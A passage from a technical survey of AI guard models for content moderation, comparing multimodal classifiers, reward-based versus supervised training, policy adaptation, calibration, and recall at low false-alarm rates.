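DynaGuard did much better on new rules of the same kind as those it was trained on. Hoover and colleagues tested it on IFEval, a set of instructions about the form of an answer, such as how to use bullet points, and treated each instruction as a policy. DynaGuard-8B caught 157 of 232 violations and wrongly flagged 43 of 309 compliant answers, for an F1 of 72.7%, almost the same as its 73.1% on DynaBench. So the model learned something that applies beyond its training policies, but perhaps only to rules about how a chatbot should reply.

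Small differences between these scores mean little. Hoover and colleagues report an F1 of 73.1% for DynaGuard-8B on DynaBench, while Feng and colleagues measured 77.3% for the same model on the same test. Evaluation settings can evidently shift a score by four points, more than most of the gains from adding a reward.

The reward did not close the accuracy gap between benchmarks either. The supervised version of AdaGuard-4B was 17.3 points less accurate on DynaBench than on AdaptiveSafety, and the gap was 17.5 points after SafePO. The gap shrank from 13.6 to 12.7 points for the 8B model and grew from 30.7 to 31.2 for the 0.6B model. If these models had learned a more general way of using policies from the reward, the gap should have narrowed more clearly.

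Adding new policies to the training data can also have a narrow effect. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a guard model with 0.6 billion parameters whose developers added training examples built from PolicyGuardBench's policies. Its score on PolicyGuardBench rose from 64.8 to 70.3, but it made only minor gains on DynaBench. The developers expected the improvement on PolicyGuardBench because the training and test policies cover the same domain. An operator with an unusual kind of rule therefore seems likely to gain more from adding policies of that kind to the training data than from a longer reward stage.

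## Images, video and audio

Developers use the same training objectives for images, video and audio as for text, but wrong verdicts are harder to explain because the model may have misidentified the item or misread the rule. For example, if a marketplace listing is a photo of a chef's knife with the caption "Selling this, $40", the guard model has to recognise the knife before it can apply the kitchen-tool exemption.

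### Perceiving the evidence

Let *z* be what the model perceives in an item *x*, and *P* the policy. The probability of a verdict *v* then has two parts:

$$p(v\mid x,P)=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(v\mid z,P)$$

Suppose a model mistakes the knife for a hunting knife in 20% of photos of chef's knives, but always applies the policy correctly to what it perceives. A tester shows it each photo under "No blades, except kitchen tools" and again under "No blades, except hunting tools". The model gets both verdicts right on 80% of the photos and both wrong on the other 20%. A model that ignores the policy gets exactly one verdict right on every photo. So if the verdict changes in the wrong direction, the model probably misread the picture, and if it doesn't change, the model probably didn't use the policy. An ordinary F1 score, label-only training and a verdict reward don't distinguish between these two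 kinds of error.

Text and an image can be harmless separately but harmful together. *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the sentence "I want to fly" next to a photo of a person standing on a rooftop. A system that scores the text and the image separately will miss the harm. *GuardReasoner-Omni* describes further difficulties with sound and video. A transcript leaves out a hostile tone or background noise, and single frames leave out the order of events.

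Judging a video frame by frame can also cause false alarms. To test image models on video, the GuardReasoner-Omni team gave them sixteen frames from each video and counted the video as harmful if the model flagged any of them. If a model wrongly flags 3% of safe frames and its errors are independent, it will flag 39% of safe videos. Frames from one video resemble each other, so the real rate would be lower, but each added frame can only increase the chance that a video is flagged.

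Critiques are also less reliable for images, video and audio than for text. A teacher model given the label "unsafe" for a recording will write a critique even if it can't detect what makes the recording threatening. A guard model trained to imitate that critique may then learn to report things that are not in the recording.

### OmniGuard

Zhu and colleagues built OmniGuard to judge text, images, video, audio and combinations of them. They fine-tuned the three- and seven-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Omni, an Alibaba model that accepts all four media. They report over 210,000 training examples, but the sources they list add up to about 250,000.

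| Medium | Training examples | Teacher that wrote the critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 149,034 | gpt-oss-120b |
| Video | 60,340 | Qwen3-VL-235B |
| Audio | 23,617 | Kimi-Audio-7B |
| Images | 14,679 | Qwen3-VL-235B |
| Images with text | 2,240 | Qwen3-VL-235B |

Each teacher received the content, the correct label and any violated categories, and wrote a critique explaining the label. The audio teacher is much smaller than the others and is not a strong classifier itself. Its F1 was 37.5% on MuTox, a set of recordings that test for toxic speech, and 77.4% on prompts from WildGuardMix read aloud by a speech synthesiser. The seven-billion-parameter OmniGuard reached 43.7% and 87.8%. A student can outperform its teacher because its labels come from the datasets. The critiques, however, come from the teacher, and Zhu and colleagues describe no check on whether they match the recordings.

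**The objective.** The paper gives the training loss as a sum of three terms, for the safety label, the categories and the critique:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{cat}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{critique}}$$

The three loss terms in Zhu and colleagues' paper almost certainly cover three parts of one answer, which would make the objective the same as ThinkGuard's. This reading fits both of the paper's descriptions, since it calls the first two terms classification losses but also says that training used a standard next-token loss. The term "classification losses" might suggest separate output layers, but the paper describes none.

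The OmniGuard paper describes the model's inference as "slow thinking" and its critique as an intermediate step in the decision, but it lists the output as label, categories and critique, in that order. If the model writes them in that order, the critique comes too late to affect the decision.

To compare training with critiques to training on labels alone, Zhu and colleagues trained a label-only version of the seven-billion-parameter model. The table gives average F1. For video and audio, the untrained model's score is the mean of the two published test scores.

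| Medium | Untrained | Labels only | Labels and critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 66.6% | 75.7% | 77.2% |
| Images | 56.3% | 74.0% | 75.2% |
| Video | 66.5% | 79.8% | 81.4% |
| Audio | 54.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |

Labels account for between 81% and 94% of the improvement, depending on the medium, and critiques add 1.2 to 2.1 points. Each version had one training run, so any one of these gains could be chance, but all four are positive and consistent with the results for text. The gain on images may be only 0.9 points, because the main results table lists 74.9% for the seven-billion-parameter model and 75.2% for the smaller one.

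The paper also lists exactly as many test images as training images for all three image datasets, for example 8,109 of each for UnsafeBench, a benchmark of harmful pictures. The GuardReasoner-Omni team counts 2,037 images in its UnsafeBench test. If Zhu and colleagues had tested on their training images, the scores would mean little. A copying error in the table is more likely, because an F1 of only 72% would be surprisingly low after training on the test images for three passes.

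The difference between the two versions seems to matter more on tests that combine media. The version trained only on labels was less accurate than the untrained model on Video-SafetyBench, which pairs videos with text, and on AIAH, which pairs audio with text. The version trained with critiques improved on both, and on a test that pairs images with text. Zhu and colleagues conclude that training on labels alone does not generalise to complex cases.

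But they report only accuracy for these three tests, as they do for any test that contains only unsafe items. A model that flags everything scores 100% on such a test, so accuracy can't show whether the critiques taught the model to connect a sentence with a picture or only to flag more. To distinguish the two, a test would also need safe pairs, such as "I want to fly" with a photo of an airport, and the rooftop photo with a remark about the view.

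### Transfer from one medium to another

Labelled text is far easier to find than labelled audio, so it matters whether training on one medium helps with another. Zhu and colleagues tested this by training four more versions of OmniGuard, each without one medium, and comparing each version's F1 on the media it had trained on with its F1 on the medium left out.

| Medium | In the training data | Left out |
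|---|---|---|
| Text | 88.1% | 84.7% |
| Images | 78.3% | 76.8% |
| Video | 78.9% | 76.6% |
| Audio | 64.6% | 65.1% |

They report averages of 81.8% and 79.4%, but these match the means for text, images and video only. With audio included, the means are 77.5% and 75.8%. Leaving out audio was probably a mistake, since their accuracy averages include it. The omission doesn't make the method look better, because the gap is smaller with audio (1.7 points) than without it (2.4 points).

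The absolute scores are harder to accept. The model's text F1 is 88.1% here but 77.2% in the main results. The version trained without images scored 76.8% on them, higher than the full model, which was trained on images. Zhu and colleagues must have calculated these scores differently or used different tests, so they can't safely be compared with the untrained model's 56.3% on images. That comparison would have shown how much of the skill at classifying images came from training on the other media and how much Qwen2.5-Omni already had.

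Leaving one medium out of training can also leave the same content in another. One of the two audio tests consists of WildGuardMix prompts read aloud, and the version trained without audio was still trained on written prompts from the same collection. Zhu and colleagues also found that leaving out text lowered the score on the spoken prompts. Labels for written requests will therefore probably help with the same kind of request in speech. These results are weak evidence about recordings in which the harm is in the tone, because a synthesiser reading out a prompt would hardly convey it.

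GuardReasoner-VL, an earlier relative of GuardReasoner-Omni, gives some idea of how well training on images transfers to video. It is based on Qwen2.5-VL, which reads text and images, and its training set has 123,000 examples with 631,000 reasoning steps but no video. Its developers used supervised training, then reinforcement learning with a reward that accounts for length. The GuardReasoner-Omni team tested the seven-billion-parameter version on sixteen frames per video. That version had an F1 of 86.3% on XD-Violence and 76.1% on UCF-Crime, two collections of violent or criminal scenes, compared with 95.9% and 89.9% for GuardReasoner-Omni.

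Training on images evidently helps a lot when a single frame can show the violence. The GuardReasoner-Omni paper says frame-based models are weak because they lose the order of events. But its model was also trained on data from both collections, which alone might explain its lead.

### GuardReasoner-Omni and its length penalty

GuardReasoner-Omni starts from the same Qwen2.5-Omni models as OmniGuard, but it generates reasoning before its verdicts, and its developers added a reward to the training. It classifies a user's request and an AI system's response separately.

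The training set has 181,000 examples. Qwen3.5-397B wrote most of the reasoning traces, and MiMo-v2.5 wrote those for audio. Both models had the correct labels. A judge model then checked whether each trace supported the label, covered all the harmful elements and was faithful to the input, and the teacher model revised the faulty steps. The developers discarded an example if three attempts failed to produce a valid trace with the right labels. This procedure is more careful than OmniGuard's, but the judge can detect invented sounds only if it receives the audio as input.

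After supervised training, the developers had the model answer each example eight times and kept those with both right and wrong answers. They trained on these with GRPO. Each correct verdict earns 0.5, and an answer that breaks the format earns nothing. If both verdicts are right, the reward also includes a penalty for length, where *L* is the number of tokens in the answer:

$$0.4\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\max(0,\,L-250)}{250}\right)$$

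The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so the penalty never exceeds 0.4.

| Verdicts | Length | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 250 tokens or fewer | 1.00 |
| Both right | 280 tokens | 0.95 |
| Both right | 500 tokens | 0.70 |
| Both right | 2,000 tokens | 0.60 |
| One right | any | 0.50 |
| Neither right | any | 0 |

A fully correct answer, however long, always receives a higher reward than a half-correct one. Wrong answers carry no penalty, so the reward doesn't discourage the model from thinking longer about cases it still gets wrong.

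GRPO can magnify this small length penalty. If all eight answers in a group are fully correct, but seven are under 250 tokens and one has 280, the long answer's reward is only 0.05 lower than the others'. After GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the long answer's advantage is −2.65, the same as a wrong answer would receive among seven right ones. Once the model gets an example right every time, it can only learn about length from that example.

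The developers separated the effects of the reward and the penalty. The table gives average F1 on requests and on responses, then average length in tokens.

| Training | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 85.34% / 71.46% / 278 | 85.35% / 71.81% / 280 |
| Plus GRPO, no length penalty | 86.19% / 71.43% / 281 | 86.05% / 73.05% / 280 |
| Plus GRPO and length penalty | 86.20% / 72.77% / 177 | 86.39% / 72.85% / 177 |

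For the larger model, the full reward stage added about one point on both tasks and made answers 37% shorter. The length penalty, which begins at 250 tokens, caused all of the shortening. With the plain reward, answers stayed the same length, unlike in the experiments at Meta and with GSPR, where explanations shrank during reward training. The shortened answers averaged 177 tokens. Lengths vary from answer to answer, so keeping most answers under 250 tokens probably required an average this low.

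The reduction in tokens is large at both sizes, but the gain in accuracy is less certain. The developers don't report results for a version with further supervised training on the same hard examples, or for a label-only version.

Their averages also weight each benchmark by its size. SPA-VL, a set of images with text, supplies 14,000 of the 20,957 response items, so the response score mostly reflects performance on SPA-VL. On image requests, GuardReasoner-Omni leads GuardReasoner-VL by 16 points, and about 96% of that lead comes from SPA-VL and HoliSafe, another set of images with text. SPA-VL is also one of GuardReasoner-Omni's training sources. On VLGuard, which contains only images in this evaluation, the older GuardReasoner-VL scored higher, with 77.9% against 75.2%.

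Comparing OmniGuard with GuardReasoner-Omni gives only weak evidence about the effect of a reward. They share a base model, and only GuardReasoner-Omni was trained with a reward, but they also differ in teachers, training data, the order of reasoning and verdict, and how their developers average scores. Their versions of the MuTox test differ too, with 1,945 items for OmniGuard and 1,148 for GuardReasoner-Omni. In the published results, GuardReasoner-Omni scores higher on UnsafeBench (81.7% against 72.2%), and OmniGuard scores higher on SafeSora, a set of AI-generated videos (71.8% against 57.9%). GuardReasoner-Omni's comparison of its own training stages is better evidence about the reward, and shows a gain of about a point.

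Neither paper tests whether verdicts change to match when the policy changes. OmniGuard's prompt contains safety guidelines, but its developers deliberately kept the instructions fixed. GuardReasoner-Omni's prompt contains no written policy, only an instruction to judge whether the request and response are harmful. Its developers leave adapting to different policies for future work.

### Hateful memes

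Memes are a good test of whether a classifier can combine evidence from images and text, because a harmless photo and a harmless caption can together make a hateful joke. Training with a plain reward did worse on memes than training on labels.

Mei, Sun and colleagues (*ExPO-HM*, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL models with three and seven billion parameters on three meme datasets. Training on labels alone consistently worked better than training on the model's own explanations that had led to the right verdict, even when the label-only model had to explain before answering. GRPO with a reward for format and accuracy also did worse than label-only training, although it started from a model already trained on detailed labels, such as the target group and the type of attack.

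Mei and colleagues trace this to explanations that fail to identify whom the meme attacks or how. If the explanation leaves out that a caption is aimed at the people in the photo, the model concludes that the meme is "benign". A reward for the right yes-or-no answer provides little information about what the explanation missed.

Their own method makes three changes. Supervised training puts a policy manual that defines each kind of attack and target in the prompt, and the reference answer is the detailed label alone. They left out human-written explanations because they made results worse. GRPO then starts with the detailed labels and adds yes-or-no questions only in the second half of training. Several other schedules worked about as well, as long as the detailed labels came first. This fits the earlier point that faulty reasoning often leads to the right answer to a yes-or-no question by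 chance.

The last change is a bonus based on how certain the model is of its decision *d* once it has written its explanation *e*. The measure is entropy, which is zero when the model is completely certain:

$$H=-\sum_d p(d\mid x,e)\,\log p(d\mid x,e)$$

The bonus changes gradually between entropies of 0.1 and 0.5 (using natural logarithms), which correspond to about 98% and 80% certainty in a yes-or-no decision.

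| Verdict | Certainty | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 98% or more | +0.20 |
| Right | 80% or less | 0 |
| Wrong | 80% or less | +0.20 |
| Wrong | 98% or more | −0.05 |

A correct verdict still earns 1 as well, so a hesitant mistake never earns more than a right answer. The bonus also provides a training signal when every answer in a group is wrong, because GRPO then favours the hesitant ones. This makes the model less confident in its mistake but doesn't show it the right answer.

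Mei and colleagues use this certainty as a proxy for the quality of the explanation, but it is only a partial one. It measures how strongly an explanation leads to the verdict, and an invented insult can do that as well as a real one. If the meme is hateful, a model that invents an insult to explain why still earns the full bonus.

They report F1 scores up to 15 points higher than plain GRPO with the same amount of computation, and up to 17 points higher than preference training. The 15-point gain reflects all three changes together. They describe their model as the first to explain a meme before judging whether it is hateful and still beat direct classification. The manuals come from each dataset's labels and guidelines, so the model is trained under a fixed policy.

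### Operators' own rules for video

Some developers have trained video and image models to take the operator's policy as input at run time. Chen, Pinto and colleagues (2024) did this for video in *SAFEWATCH*, before most of the work described so far. They started from InternVL2-8B, a general-purpose model, and built a dataset of two million videos in six categories of harm. Several AI models proposed and debated the labels, and people checked samples.

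SafeWatch's training had two supervised stages followed by preference training. The preference pairs favoured short, specific explanations and were meant to reduce false alarms. The model's output is a description of the video, followed by a verdict for each rule and then an explanation.

SafeWatch encodes each rule separately and gives all of them the same position in the input, so their order doesn't affect the verdict, as it can in other models when testers shuffle the rules. But one rule's text can't influence how the model encodes another's, which may make it harder to apply an exception written elsewhere in the policy. SafeWatch also keeps only the parts of the video most relevant to each rule. Chen and colleagues found that discarding 90% of the video tokens reduced performance by less than 1%.

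On real videos from its own benchmark, SafeWatch had an average accuracy of 72.6%, compared with 29.1% for the untrained model and 43.4% for GPT-4o. It also did well on three categories missing from its training data:

| Model | Child safety | Firearms | Road accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeWatch | 81.8% | 87.8% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 77.0% | 85.6% | 67.3% |
| InternVL2-26B | 47.9% | 84.3% | 27.9% |

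This is good evidence that SafeWatch can handle new kinds of content, but a general sense of what looks dangerous would help with all three categories.

Chen and colleagues then changed the policies themselves. SafeWatch's accuracy was 64.7% when they shuffled and reworded the rules without changing their meaning, and 64.5% when they declared one subcategory of harm safe. Both scores are about eight points below its usual accuracy, while GPT-4o lost less than two points in either case. The order of the rules can't affect SafeWatch, so unfamiliar wording is the likely cause of the first drop. This suggests that SafeWatch may struggle with policies operators write themselves, which it is meant to read, although it was still much more accurate than GPT-4o.

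The second test shares a weakness with any overall score under a changed policy, which is that a model can ignore the change and score almost as well. The benchmark has about thirty subcategories. If declaring one of them safe reversed one verdict in thirty, a model with 72.6% accuracy that ignored the change would lose only about 1.5 points.

### The same images under five policies

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (March 2026) tests changed policies more directly. A team from Fudan University, Tencent and Peking University collected harmful images and used an image editor to make a safe version of each, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled every image under five policies written by Gemini. All the images are safe under the most permissive policy, L1, while 59% are unsafe under the strictest, L5, a religious code that bans even kissing.

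The edited images test perception, because a small detail in the image changes while the policy stays the same. The five policies test whether the model uses the rules. The team reports a separate score for each policy (accuracy for L1 and F1 for L2 to L5) but no paired score.

The team's full method begins with supervised training in which the model describes images without judging them. Qwen2.5-VL tends to describe harmful images vaguely, so the team had a more permissive model add the missing details to Qwen's own captions, then trained Qwen on about 100,000 of the rewritten captions. This raised F1 on UnsafeBench from 41.7% to 67.0%, compared with 53.2% without the rewriting step. GRPO with image-and-policy pairs then raised it from 67.0% to 72.2%.

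Most of the gain thus came from learning to describe what is in the picture, which suggests that the untrained model mainly failed to detect or report the evidence. Alternatively, a model trained on so many captions of harmful images may simply flag more images.

The team also trained a version with GRPO alone, on the data used to train QwenGuard-7B, an existing supervised guard model. The policies in those data vary within nine fixed categories.

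| Model | QwenGuard's own benchmark | UnsafeBench | Five policies | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.1% | 41.7% | 48.7% | 56.9% |
| Supervised (QwenGuard-7B) | 84.6% | 43.6% | 32.8% | 36.0% |
| GRPO alone | 71.8% | 62.4% | 45.6% | 57.0% |

Few experiments compare training on a reward with training by imitation on the same examples. In this one, the reward had a clear advantage outside the training policies. Imitation did 13 points better on its own benchmark, but 19 points worse on UnsafeBench and 13 points worse under the five policies. Part of QwenGuard's loss on general questions comes from format, because it can answer a multiple-choice question with a safety report. This does little to excuse the loss, since the model has to follow an operator's instructions.

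Under the five policies, though, the model trained with the reward scored three points lower than the untrained one, so the reward preserved most of an existing ability but did not improve it. When the team also trained on edited pairs of images, the score rose to 49.4%, less than a point above the untrained model. The paper mentions both 128 images and 62 pairs, but every accuracy it reports under L1 fits a total of 118 images. With a test that small, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about nine points, so the gain is not meaningful.

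The team also trained models on a single policy, with either method, and tested them on all five. The results help to explain why the reward did less damage.

| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 20.6% | 37.4% | 70.9% | 70.3% |
| Supervised, L1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward, L1 | 50.0% | 20.6% | 35.0% | 71.0% | 65.7% |
| Supervised, L4 | 62.7% | 14.6% | 41.0% | 73.7% | 58.4% |
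| Reward, L4 | 43.2% | 19.2% | 38.6% | 75.2% | 73.6% |
| Supervised, L5 | 40.7% | 19.2% | 41.0% | 73.0% | 84.4% |
| Reward, L5 | 42.4% | 18.4% | 37.8% | 71.6% | 72.9% |

Every correct label under L1 is "safe", so the supervised model learned to answer "safe" to everything and found no violations under the other policies. The team says the reward partly fixes this kind of overfitting. But a model that always answers "safe" would also earn the highest possible reward under L1. The model trained with the reward avoided this because it had barely learned L1, where its accuracy rose only from 47.5% to 50%.

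The L5 results follow the same pattern. Supervised training raised F1 on L5 by 14 points, while training with the reward raised it by less than three. Because 59% of the images are unsafe, flagging every image would give an F1 of 74%, and only the supervised model did better than that. Supervised training on L5 also did little harm elsewhere, matching or beating training with the reward on L2, L3 and L4 and trailing it by less than two points on L1.

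As described earlier, the reward has little effect on verdicts the model is already confident about, which may explain why these models changed so little. If so, the reward is a safe choice for an operator who wants to keep a general-purpose model's ability to read policies, but it is a poor way to teach the model an unusual rule. The team did not include a supervised model trained on several policies that disagree about the same images, as in *PolicyShiftGuard*. Such a model would have been a stronger baseline than one trained on a single policy.

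## Output form, decision threshold and cost

A verdict without a score gives an operator one fixed trade-off between missed violations and false alarms. A forum that hides flagged posts automatically might accept false alarms on 1% of safe posts, while one that sends them to human reviewers might accept 10%. If the guard model gives each post a score, both forums can use the same model and set their own thresholds.

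### How the false-alarm rate affects precision

Suppose a marketplace receives a million listings a day and 0.5% of them are violations. That makes 5,000 violations and 995,000 safe listings. With a share *π* of violations, a recall of *r* and a false-alarm rate of *f*,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

The table keeps recall at 80%, so the model always catches 4,000 violations.

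| False-alarm rate | Safe listings flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,500 | 3.9% |
| 1% | 9,950 | 28.7% |
| 0.1% | 995 | 80.1% |

The model in the first row would have a precision of 89% and an F1 of 84% on a test where half the items are violations, but on the marketplace 96% of its flags would be wrong.

A model's recall falls as the threshold rises, so an operator needs to know the recall at a particular false-alarm rate. To set a threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate, the operator can score a sample of safe listings and pick the value that 1% of them exceed. With 1,000 safe listings, only ten are above the threshold, and the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. A new policy can also shift the scores, so the operator has to check the threshold again on items labelled under that policy.

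### Where scores come from

**Label tokens.** A guard model that writes text already assigns a probability to each label. Google's ShieldGemma, for example, answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the content breaks a rule. If the model's raw scores for the two tokens are *z*_yes and *z*_no, the violation score is

$$s=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

Next-token training on one label is nearly the same as training a two-class classifier, so this score needs no extra loss. The loss is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that its average is lowest when the score equals the true probability of a violation. If 70% of listings that look alike to the model are violations, its average loss on them is −0.7 log *s* − 0.3 log(1 − *s*), which is lowest at *s* = 0.7.

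**Classification heads.** A developer can instead add a small output layer that computes *s* = *σ*(*w*·*h* + *b*), where *h* is the model's hidden state after it has processed the policy and the content. The loss is binary cross-entropy, which is also a proper scoring rule. The label-token score is the same calculation with *w* set to the difference between the two labels' output weights. A head can score every category in one pass, with one output for each, but its weights start untrained, and each new output needs labelled examples.

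**Small encoders.** *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) uses a model with 0.3 billion parameters that reads its input in both directions and generates no text. The input lists the possible labels, each preceded by a marker, and then gives the content to be classified. The hidden state at each marker combines information about the label and the content, and a small network shared by all labels converts it into a score. Training uses cross-entropy for the choice between safe and unsafe, separate binary cross-entropy terms for harm categories and jailbreak strategies, and a term that discourages overconfidence.

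An operator can leave labels out of GLiGuard's input at run time, but the model may not be able to follow a new policy, because Zaratiana and colleagues trained it on a fixed set of labels and leave tests with other sets to future work.

**Repeated sampling.** When a model reasons before its verdict, the full score is the probability of "violating" averaged over every reasoning trace the model could write. An operator can estimate this by sampling several traces and averaging the results. This needs no separate loss, because the model trains by imitation or with a verdict reward. Compute grows with the number of traces. If the operator only counts verdicts, eight traces give only nine possible scores. If more than 1% of safe items get eight "violating" verdicts, any threshold that flags anything will have a false-alarm rate above 1%.

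Most systems sample a single trace, which tends to give extreme scores. For example, a model might score the listing "Japanese knife, very sharp, $40" on the marketplace that exempts kitchen tools. Suppose 70% of its traces classify the item as a kitchen knife and end with a violation score of 0.01, while 30% classify it as a weapon and end with 0.99. The average of 0.30 reasonably reflects the uncertainty, but any single trace gives 0.01 or 0.99 because the model classifies the knife before it gives the score. If the listing is in fact safe, it has a 30% chance of ranking among the most certain violations.

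### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If a model is 95% confident in each of 100 verdicts and 80 are right, the gap for that group is 15 percentage points.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used label-token scores to measure the calibration of nine guard models on 12 public datasets. When the models judged users' prompts, average calibration error ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard. For chatbots' responses it ranged from 11.4% to 28.0%. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence.

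Calibration also depended on which chatbot had written the response. Llama Guard's calibration error was 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on those from Solar. An operator who changes chatbots should therefore recheck the threshold.

WildGuard must have been underconfident about many of the jailbreak attacks it classified correctly, although Liu and colleagues describe overconfidence as the general problem. On prompts with these attacks, it had an F1 of 92.8% and a calibration error of 34.9%. An F1 that high means that at most about 13% of the verdicts were wrong. Overconfidence can't add more to the calibration error than the share of wrong verdicts, so it accounts for at most about 13 of the 34.9 percentage points.

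Two recommended corrections need no retraining. Temperature scaling divides the difference between the two label scores by a constant fitted on labelled examples. Contextual calibration estimates the model's bias towards one label when the input has no real content, then subtracts it. Temperature scaling worked better for responses, and contextual calibration worked better for prompts.

With two labels, both corrections keep the items in the same order. They can make a score of 0.9 mean a 90% chance of a violation, which helps an operator who wants to treat 0.5 as an even chance. They can't improve recall at a 1% false-alarm rate, because the same safe items stay near the top of the ranking. Poor ranking is a more serious fault than poor calibration for an operator who sets the threshold on labelled data.

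### How reasoning affects recall

The clearest evidence on ranking comes from *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), which tested a guard model. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on GuardReasoner's training data, which includes reasoning traces, and tested it on nine safety benchmarks, once with a trace before the label and once with the label alone. Scores came from the label tokens in both cases.

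| Measure | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| AUROC | 0.855 | 0.884 |
| Recall at 0.1% false alarms | 3.7% | 19.8% |
| Recall at 1% false alarms | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Recall at 5% false alarms | 46.0% | 62.6% |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the model would catch 690 violations a day on the marketplace if it reasoned first and 2,000 if it answered directly. Answering directly gave higher recall at this rate on all nine benchmarks, so the result does not depend on one unusual dataset. However, it comes from a single fine-tuned guard model.

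Chegini and colleagues describe a trade-off in which reasoning improves accuracy but lowers recall when false alarms must be rare. For this model, even the accuracy gain is doubtful. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, reasoning raised accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 from 66.6% to 81.4%, but it lowered AUROC, which measures ranking across all thresholds, from 0.950 to 0.921. The scores produced without reasoning ranked the items better, but 0.5 was a poor threshold for them. A different threshold might have removed much of reasoning's accuracy advantage.

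The paper attributes the lost recall to extreme scores. With reasoning, most scores fell below 10% or above 90%, and many wrong verdicts had scores as extreme as those of right ones. The paper also reports the scores the model gave when stopped at different points in its reasoning. In one example, the score of a safe message rose from 9% to 99%. The average scores rose too, but they cover only false alarms, which by definition end above 50%, so some rise was inevitable. Including only false alarms doesn't explain why the scores came so close to certainty.

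Fine-tuning seems to account for most of the recall that Llama-3-8B loses when it reasons. At 1% false alarms, fine-tuning lowered the model's recall with reasoning from 29.5% to 13.8% and raised its recall without reasoning from 31.8% to 40.0%. This fits the earlier point that a model trained to imitate reasoning traces learns to output whatever label the trace implies. But fine-tuning can't be the only cause, because QwQ-32B, a general-purpose reasoning model tested without further fine-tuning, had a recall of 8.1% with reasoning and 31.7% without.

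In a separate test, asking QwQ-32B to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 gave lower recall than using its label-token scores. Recall from stated confidence was 15.5% with reasoning and 10.0% without, compared with 16.8% and 30.6% from label tokens. Models tend to repeat a few round numbers when stating their confidence, so many items get the same score. Label-token scores can also tie, because software may round very high probabilities to the same value. A developer can avoid some of these ties by storing the raw difference between the two labels' scores.

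Chegini and colleagues' preferred remedy is to average the scores produced with and without reasoning. This worked well for detecting answers that aren't supported by their source documents, a task where reasoning sometimes raised recall. It helped little on the safety benchmarks. Qwen2.5-32B had a recall of 33.0% with the average, 24.1% with reasoning and 36.1% without, so an operator using the average would have to generate a reasoning trace and would still catch fewer violations than with a direct answer. They did not report averages for the fine-tuned guard model.

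### How rewards affect confidence

A verdict reward pushes scores towards the extremes even without a trace. Suppose again that 70% of similar listings are violations. The expected reward for a model that answers "violating" with probability *s* is

$$0.7s+0.3(1-s)=0.3+0.4s$$

The expected reward is highest at *s* = 1, where the model always gives the likelier verdict, whereas next-token training on the same labels has its lowest loss at *s* = 0.7. With a reasoning trace, the expected reward depends in the same way on the average of *s* over traces, so it is again highest when the model always gives the likelier verdict.

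Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, studied this effect in question answering and mathematics. They did not test guard models, so their results only suggest what might happen in moderation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs to create uncertainty. One version received a reward only for correct answers. The other also stated a confidence *q*, and its reward subtracted the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the confidence and the result:

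$$R=c-(q-c)^2,\qquad c=1\text{ if the answer is right, }0\text{ if wrong}$$

The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.25 at 50%. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, stating a confidence of *p* maximizes the expected reward, which is then *p*². The model therefore still gets the highest expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
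|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, ordinary reward training reduced calibration error from 0.53 to 0.37, although Damani and colleagues say that such training harms calibration. A model that states full confidence in every answer has a calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers. For the model trained only on correctness, that share was 0.37 on HotpotQA and 0.46 elsewhere, which exactly matches its reported calibration errors. Its stated confidence also separated right from wrong answers no better than chance. The model apparently stated full confidence in almost every answer, and its calibration improved on HotpotQA only because it made fewer mistakes.

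The probability of the answer tokens was also badly calibrated, with an error of 0.36. Damani and colleagues attribute this to the model usually settling on an answer during its reasoning. But this probability had the highest AUROC of any method on HotpotQA, at 0.72 against 0.69 for the Brier-trained confidence. On other tests, the Brier-trained confidence had the higher AUROC, at 0.68 against 0.60. An operator who only needs to rank items might therefore gain little from the new reward on familiar content but more on unfamiliar content.

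Averaging several sampled confidence estimates for the same answer improved the Brier score only modestly, because the estimates were usually close together. Sampling several answers and weighting each vote by its stated confidence raised accuracy more than an ordinary majority vote did. Neither experiment measured recall at a low false-alarm rate.

The Brier reward would be simple to apply to a guard model, because the correct label already provides *c*. The certainty bonus for hateful memes described earlier is not a substitute, because it can reward a model for overstating its confidence. A model that is right 60% of the time earns an average bonus of 0.10 if it reports at least 98% certainty, but 0.08 if it reports at most 80%.

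### Tokens and latency

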